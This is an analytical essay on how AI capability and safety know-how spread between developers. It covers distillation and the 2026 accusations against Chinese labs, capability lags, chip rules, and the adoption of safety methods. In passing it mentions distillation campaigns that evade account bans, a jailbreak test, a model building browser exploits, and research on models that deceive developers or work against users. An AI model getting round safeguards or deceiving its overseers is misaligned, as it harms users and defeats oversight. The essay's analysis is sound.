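Training on a teacher's answers is an early step. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks it helps most when a developer is entering a new field, such as research-level physics, where its model has no useful behavior to build on. A long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows. In reinforcement learning, the student mostly has to learn from its own attempts, which a rival's answers cannot replace, and producing those attempts takes up most of the computing power.

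Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Ai2's researchers and others who build training data in the open have struggled to get good results from the strongest models, and often found that a smaller model was a better teacher. Some teachers make the student model worse. Interconnects treats the choice of teacher as a research problem, which means a developer needs skilled staff and experiments to benefit from someone else's outputs.

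Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Lambert publicly advocates for open models and so has reason to play down the charge that they are copies. But the technical argument does not depend on Lambert's motives, and Epoch AI gives the same reason for doubting that distillation alone could explain how followers' models learned to reason.

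### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so by its account the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

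Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It released a new model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model. A rival can therefore start learning from a model within a day of its release, although training another model on the answers takes much longer.

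The number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba grew during the year. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report, lists 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September Anthropic put the total from May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

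Others had made similar accusations by then. OpenAI and Google had described such attempts in February, according to Just Security. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies alleged "industrial-scale" distillation since at least late 2024. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September.

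Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which could noticeably improve a model in the later stages of training. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens for the student models it trained on R1's outputs, and RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* says a leading open collection of reasoning examples contains about 10 billion. But Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible and probably the work of a small team.

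There are good reasons to be careful with these counts. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusation, warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it already supported. In addition, not every exchange becomes training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. That would be deceptive, but it would not by itself train Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. At that rate, forwarding would account for only about 2.8 million of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July.

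### Replies and outside evidence

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer Chan's questions about the American agencies' claims. The most specific reply came in July from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. According to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Xian pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

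Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3. The dates are strong evidence against the claim about Fable, but they don't rule out influence from older versions of Claude, which Moonshot had allegedly been using since before February.

China's government has denied the charge and defended distillation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson named no companies, though the case of Inkling fits the description. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

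Critics outside China objected mainly to the word "theft". According to Shen, several said on X that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. American companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with that output, but breaking a contract is different from stealing. A compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which would explain why the companies have lobbied politicians instead of suing.

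The best evidence that does not come from an accuser is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. A 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate a team of AI agents.

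These researchers published what they did, so distilling American models is normal in China and nobody there needs to hide all of it. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the last of these papers appeared, which supports Lambert's point that a useful teacher model need not be the newest. But the documents do not show how much of any leading model's ability came from America. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor among several, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

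The second view seems more likely. The receiver has to do too much of the work itself, and several Chinese developers have published research showing that they can. Distillation probably saved them months on particular skills, such as using software tools, and much less on the rest.

### Signs that developers share less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld both, citing competition and safety. Companies have also become more guarded about outputs. Google let users read Gemini's reasoning but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

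The record on open weights is more mixed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were the way forward, but according to Epoch AI, by early 2026 Meta was backing away from that position and planned to release open versions of its next models only "eventually". Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Baidu moved toward openness by releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

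These individual decisions do not amount to a measured decline in publication, but they suggest that the American leaders now share less than they did in 2020, while Chinese followers still publish a good deal. In the previous section's example, a follower in that position gave the leader a higher success rate than the follower itself had.

### Distance and company boundaries

Distance and company boundaries hold back different kinds of knowledge, and the table gives a rough judgement for each channel.

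| Channel | Effect of distance | Effect of the company boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code and records of failed experiments | Small | Keeps nearly everything in |
| Conversation between friends | Large | Small |
| Staff who change employers | Large, since people often stay in the same city | Delays knowledge until someone leaves |
| Rebuilding from a product | Small | Hides details, which costs rivals months |
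| Papers and open-weight models | None | None after release |
| Distillation | None, though companies refuse to sell in some countries | Small while the company sells access |

Each of these channels works at least as well nearby as far away. A paper is as useful to a reader in Hangzhou as to one in San Francisco, so its local weight is one half. Conversation would have a local weight close to 1. Any mixture of the two puts b_C above one half, unless foreign researchers' ideas are more useful than local ones.

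Distillation can spread a company's know-how even if the company has published nothing and lost no staff. The company can stop it only by giving up some sales. According to The Next Web, the campaigns that Anthropic found all used models on general sale, not Mythos, its more restricted model. Restricting access may therefore work, although Anthropic could have missed a more careful attempt. If leading developers restrict more models and publish less, a larger share of the know-how that still gets out will spread through job moves and conversation, and capability know-how will become more local than it is now.

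## How long followers take to catch up

Gaspar and Osawa's model cannot predict how long a follower lags behind a leader. Researchers usually measure the lag by placing AI models on one scale of capability and finding when a leader first scored as high as the follower's best model. The result depends heavily on the scale and on what counts as a tie. Estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to about nine months.

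### Putting models on one scale

A single test is a poor scale because models outgrow it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope k, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should then score

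1/(1 + e^(−k(C−D))).

Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5 is at 150 on the resulting scale, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The formula also shows why gaps in percent are misleading. Suppose k is 0.1 and a follower always stays 8 index points behind. When the leader scores 50% on a test, the follower scores 31%. After both have gained 30 index points, they score 95% and 90%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 5, but the follower is still 8 index points behind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily,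 gave about 3% in October. Those figures may reflect real progress, but nobody can convert them into months without knowing how hard the tests were.

An index makes a follower's lag simple to calculate. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores slightly higher, so K3 was about 5.3 months behind. This is a backward-looking lag. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast.

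### Open-weight models behind closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models at each level of capability. The average lag since January 2023 was about 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

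Epoch AI used a different method for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The four-month figure comes from a test that is lenient towards open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it won at least 5% of these comparisons, so a model that lost nine times out of ten would pass. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher best-estimate score raises the lag to six months. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives about seven months. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate of how long ago closed models were at the same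 level, and four months is closer to a lower limit.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the two estimates use different methods and four months is well within the earlier estimate's uncertainty interval.

Another index gives shorter lags. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models trailed the leaders. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. These lags are measured on the day of release, when they are smallest. If leaders keep improving and no better open-weight model appears, the lag grows by a month every month. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth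 between releases.

Lags on particular skills can be longer than the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, though the test uses only 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture.

A model this far behind can still do damage. GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

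### China behind the United States

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, the best Chinese model was 4 to 14 months behind the best American one, and seven months behind on average. At the end of that period, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

China's seven-month lag is twice the open-weight lag of 3.5 months for nearly the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. A good deal of the difference comes from how the two lags are defined. Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, narrowed the gap between open and closed models without helping China's position. Epoch AI also used a stricter definition of a tie when comparing countries, counting two models as level only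 if their scores were within one point.

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of index matters. These are scaling01's estimates of its lag behind American models at release:

| Index | From the nearest American models | From trends fitted to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. Epoch AI's index depends less on anyone's choice of weights, so the longer lags it shows are the better measure of how far know-how in general has spread.

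The newest figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October 2026. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) reported that it scores 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both men have probably seen the index, so their estimates may not be independent of it.

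Scores on the index also change as new test results come in. In May, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, which would have put it behind K3.1 Pro. A lag is meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

The index's revision makes forecasts hard to check. In July, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and predicted that it would reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. K3.1 Pro scored 162 only six and a half months after the announcement. Chinese developers may have beaten the forecast comfortably, or the revised index may give higher scores to models of this strength.

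### What the lags leave out

Leaders do not release everything they have, so release dates can understate how far behind followers are. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Followers also test their models before release, so the measured lag is wrong only by the difference between the two delays. If leaders routinely hold models back for six weeks longer than followers do, the true lag is six weeks longer than the measured one. According to scaling01, more thorough safety testing could delay American releases by about a month, which would make careful developers look slower than they are.

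Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered long documents, cyber security, biology or chemistry.

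An average can hide large differences between skills. K3 roughly matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, although Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A company that wants cheaper training runs might therefore consider K3 caught up, even though a mathematician would not.

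Some errors make the gap look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not have enough results to score several recent open-weight models, and warned that the gap at that time probably looked too large. On balance, though, the known problems make followers look closer than they are.

### Why a short lag need not mean strong spillovers

A follower can stay close to the leader without learning much from it, so a lag of about six months is not enough to show that knowledge spreads quickly across borders.

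A gap in computing power alone could explain a lag this long. Wang estimates that America has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Suppose capability depends on chips multiplied by the efficiency of training methods, and the leader doubles this product every three months. A follower with equally good methods but one eighth of the chips would be three doublings, or nine months, behind, whether it had copied all those methods or invented them itself. If its methods were half as efficient, it would be a year behind.

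The doubling time is an assumption, and a country's total computing power is only a rough guide to what one developer can use. Still, a short lag despite far fewer chips suggests that Chinese methods are good, though it doesn't show where they came from. Researchers who have read the same papers and run into the same problem may well find the same solution, in which case the spillover happened years ago, when they read the papers.

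A follower can also narrow the gap by renting more chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models to do research. Only some of these are spillovers, because a smuggled chip is a rival good and a training environment bought at full price is an ordinary purchase.

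Distillation counts as a spillover, but it works only while the follower can get answers from the leader's model. A follower that depends on it could be four months behind this year and much further behind next year if it loses that access.

Schaeffer and tilmanr want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. Followers would slow down too if they rely on the leaders' knowledge, but if they make progress on their own, they would keep going, and the lag would shrink by up to a month for every month the leaders stood still. A slowdown would therefore be a much better test of spillovers than the present lag. Cutting followers off from the leaders would be another test, and American companies and the US government partly did this in 2026.

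### The limits on chips and distillation in 2026

Chinese developers had been able to use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), suppliers of American chips now need a licence if a data centre abroad provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

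That is a low limit for training a leading model. At about 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need around seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5, and K3 is much larger.

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made their models harder to distill. On 26 November, Reuters reported on the effects of this and the chip rule, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). According to Reuters, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, it released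 GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times that size, but a comparison by size does not measure how many months it trails the leading models.

Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. A longer wait would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last one. A developer that is five months behind at each release and releases every six months is eight months behind on average, assuming steady progress at the frontier. With a year between releases, it is 11 months behind on average. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce both averages.

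These reports suggest that at least some of the followers' speed depended on things that Americans could withhold, but they do not show how much of that speed came from knowledge. GLM-5.5 missed a November date, but the rule took effect only on the 19th, so it cannot easily explain the delay unless suppliers had cut Z.ai off earlier. That points towards the distillation safeguards as the cause, though large projects also run late for ordinary reasons. The longer delays are forecasts. Data centres already in operation have 90 days to apply for a licence, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, so much of the rule's effect had yet to appear by the end of November.

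Both companies are also adapting. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has started to distill Google and Meta models instead, is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. 陳 adds that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. If K4 arrives on time, that could mean either that Moonshot never needed American knowledge or that it found another source.

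Better data on the delays would not fully solve the problem, because distillation and computing power can replace each other. Suppose a new model takes 100 units of computing power, or 60 with distillation, and the developer can get 10 units a month. With distillation, it finishes in 6 months. Losing only distillation raises that to 10 months, losing only half its chips raises it to 12, and losing both raises it to 20. Losing both therefore adds 14 months, while the separate losses add only 4 and 6. The remaining 4 months come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between knowledge and chips.

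A cleaner test would need a developer that lost access to either computing power or the leaders' answers, but not both. Z.ai has its own data centre, so it is probably less exposed to the chip rule than Moonshot, which rents its computing power and did much of its work on K3 with chips abroad. If the two fell behind by the same amount, the safeguards against distillation would be the likelier cause. This comparison would still measure only what followers had learned from the leaders' answers, because both companies can still read papers, use open-weight models and hire researchers from other developers.

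## How safety know-how reaches other developers

Followers trailed the leaders in capability by roughly six months in 2026, but nobody seems to have measured the equivalent lag for safety, the time between one developer's first use of a safety method and another's. Safety know-how has no scale like Epoch AI's index, so the evidence on how it spreads is indirect: counts of papers, accounts by staff, the dates when companies adopted particular practices, and ratings by outsiders.

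A safety method can protect a follower's model only after the developer that found it publishes it or shares it privately. The follower then needs the staff, chips and models to make it work, and a motive to use it. That motive is often weaker for safety know-how than for capability know-how.

### What developers publish

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024, counting only work on large-scale misuse and accidents. Few or none dealt with accidents involving several AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, or models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Companies have little commercial reason to work on these topics, so followers may have little to learn about them from the leaders.

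Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much wider definition that also includes bias and the reliability of products already on sale. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They sorted the papers by title and abstract with help from an OpenAI model, and classed 1,178 of 9,439 (12%) as safety and reliability research. The total may count the safety papers twice, because the separate figures for companies and universities add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer. If so, the share is 14%.

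When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers cite safety work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than safety work from any of the six universities. If one of these companies published less, followers would probably notice. There is some evidence that companies have begun to publish less, since the number of AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

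Only four of the papers dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers once a model is on sale. Companies run these systems every day and see where they fail, so much of their practical safety know-how has probably never appeared in a paper.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke estimated how safety's share of each company's research has changed. Finke gave a Google model the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate website, which Finke had not included, so the fall may not be real.

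They also raised the more basic problem that leading developers rarely publish research that would improve rivals' models. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of each. Safety then makes up 20% of its publications. If it later publishes only 10 of the capability projects, safety's share rises to 50% without any additional safety research. For the same reason, we can't use any of these counts to work out what proportion of the companies' safety work becomes public.

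### Why some safety work stays private

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former staff, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company's withholding of important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might do this to remain the only one that customers consider safe. If it expects stricter laws, it might save its methods until rivals are struggling to comply. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, because people would ask why the company wasn't using it. Managers may also resist publishing a paper that describes a danger without offering a solution.

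The essay acknowledges that most unpublished safety work probably has a more innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes time that a team could spend on the next model, and many useful fixes seem too small or too close to earlier work to be worth publishing. Some results should also stay private, because details of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and some safety research would help rivals build more capable models. Another concern is that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

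Staff agree that some safety work stays inside their companies but disagree on how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited partly by the effort involved.

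In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If such an embargo covered a safety method, other developers could reach the dangerous capability before the method was published. Suppose a leader's model acquires a dangerous ability in January and the company has a safeguard by April. A follower six months behind has an equally dangerous model in July. Publishing the safeguard in April would give the follower three months to prepare. If the leader waits until October, the follower runs its model without the safeguard for three months, even if it would have adopted the method immediately.

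Unpublished safety know-how can still spread by word of mouth. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. According to the essay, this may help developers in the same area but is unlikely to help those in China. Capability secrets spread in the same way. For safety know-how, this local spread raises the local weight, b_S.

The essay also compares AI with self-driving cars, where there is better evidence of hoarding. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues reported on interviews with people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as a source of competitive advantage, and they feared that the data would reveal how their companies' machine-learning systems worked. One remarked that cars from many companies were driving around the Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

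The comparison with self-driving cars is limited because AI developers can usually sell a model without first showing that it is safe. A self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety knowledge is a large part of what it sells. Buyers of AI models also receive little of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, which gives developers less reason to hoard methods for preventing one, but also less reason to use them. Hoarding seems more likely with methods that prevent everyday failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, because customers will pay to avoid those.

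### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Even a published method may be hard to use or improve without a model like the one it was designed for. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it exists largely because it believes safety research has to be done on frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only in very capable models, and a safeguard that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. If this is right, few people outside the leading companies can do the research or check it, and b_S is high.

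Critics call this argument a convenient excuse for building more powerful models, and say researchers can make good progress with theory and older models. If safety research does need frontier models, results that deal with a new capability should appear soon after it and come mostly from the companies that developed it. Otherwise, the lags should be long and irregular, and many results should come from universities using models that are years behind.

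Each prediction fits some cases. In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI demonstrated the method on o1, one of the most capable models of the time, so there was almost no lag. The same year, other researchers published a way to make models behave well even when someone disturbs their internal signals. They tested it partly on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015. Nobody seems to have measured these lags across the field.

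The evidence is better on how often researchers need a frontier model at all. The table shows how a language model classified 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, by whether it judged that each one's main result depended on access to a frontier model.

| Papers and posts | Older models or theory were enough | A more capable model helped | A frontier model was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
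| All | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| With authors at leading developers | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Known to come only from elsewhere | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

So a frontier model is often useful but rarely necessary. The need was greatest in research on monitoring and controlling AI models that might work against their users, where about 9% of papers needed a frontier model, compared with none of the theoretical papers. Across all subjects, the share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, although models improved enormously over that period.

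These figures probably understate the need for frontier models because they leave out unpublished research at the leading companies, where that need would be most common. The classification is also rough. A person who checked ten of the papers agreed with the language model on only five, though none of the disagreements concerned the last column. Still, the last column would have to be many times larger to support the claim that most safety research needs frontier models.

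Followers' open-weight models are part of the reason. Of the papers whose models are known, 64% used both open and closed models, 26% used only open ones, and fewer than 2% used only a company's internal models. So when a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, safety researchers everywhere can study it, including those at the leading American developers.

A follower that wants to use a safety method is also better placed than a university researcher, because it has full access to its own model. It is about six months behind the leaders, so they have already seen many of the problems it meets. A shortage of staff or money is more likely to hold it back. A published test is nonrival, but each company needs its own people to run it, and a team of ten is 0.5% of a company of 2,000 but 5% of a company of 200.

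### How three practices spread

A *safety framework* is a written policy that states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, or 3, 8 and 17 months after Anthropic. These dates are about the closest thing in the public record to a measured safety lag, but they show only when each company published its framework, not how well the company follows it.

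Anthropic's framework was public from the first day, so nearly all of this delay was the time other developers took to adopt the practice. Outside pressure seems to have shortened it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and Zhipu AI, promised governments to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta met the deadline, but Zhipu AI did not.

Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for training models on written principles, in December 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these judgements replace human ones about harmfulness during reinforcement learning. Hugging Face published a recipe for doing this with open models in February 2024. In December 2024,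 DeepSeek reported using the approach for DeepSeek-V3, mainly on open-ended questions whose answers a computer cannot check.

Constitutional AI therefore took at most two years to get from San Francisco to Hangzhou, but DeepSeek may not have adopted it for safety. The company reported that the method improved V3's results in subjective evaluations. Developers can write principles about clear or helpful answers as easily as about harmful ones, and they save on human labour either way. Counting the companies that use the method would overstate how far its original purpose has spread. The case also suggests that safety methods spread readily when they make a model more useful.

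In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Felstead (2025) wants deeper cooperation of this kind in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and points out that the companies tested only models that were already public. Any problem they found had therefore already reached customers. Readers everywhere could learn from the published results, but only staff at two companies in the same city gained experience of testing a rival's model.

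### Chinese developers and outside ratings

Chinese developers have taken up some of these practices. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after it released the model. The leading American companies usually publish such tests on the day of release.

Independent ratings put Chinese developers well behind on safety. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both got an F. By December, the two Chinese companies had risen to a D. The institute noted that its grades depend partly on voluntary policies and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that China relies more on government rules.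 The grades cannot be converted into a lag in months, because the institute changed some of its criteria between editions.

Tests of how models behave avoid some of these problems. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. An American agency may have wanted such a result, but the difference is very large. Methods for resisting common jailbreaks were public by then, and DeepSeek clearly had engineers who could use them, so it is likelier that DeepSeek gave this work a low priority than that it lacked the know-how.

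### The cost of adopting safety methods

Safety testing uses chips and staff, and a failed test can force a developer to find the cause and retrain the model. The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that only cautious developers will do this work unless governments require everyone to. Each new safety method would then slow cautious developers down, and reckless ones could overtake them. Cautious developers may also lose business. The essay gives the example of Anthropic, which the US government labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department, stopping federal contractors from using its products.

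The delay from safety testing looks modest so far. scaling01 thought testing might take a month, which corresponds to about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with the 8 points that separated the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. A company with a clear lead can accept such a delay. For a follower with several rivals at almost the same level, a month may determine which of them customers try first.

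The essay gives several reasons its argument could be wrong. Customers may prefer a supplier that protects their data, investors may fear a public accident, and a reckless developer may lose more time to a serious failure than it saved by skipping tests. Even reckless developers may adopt the cheapest safety methods. According to the essay, these effects are probably weak, because investors have shown little interest in paying for safety research and customers notice different failures from the ones that threaten everyone.

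The record since then only partly supports the argument. The three companies with the best grades in 2025 were also the three at the frontier in late 2026, so caution has not made them lose their lead. But this does not show that safety work earns back what it costs, because a company that is already rich and ahead can more easily afford a safety team.

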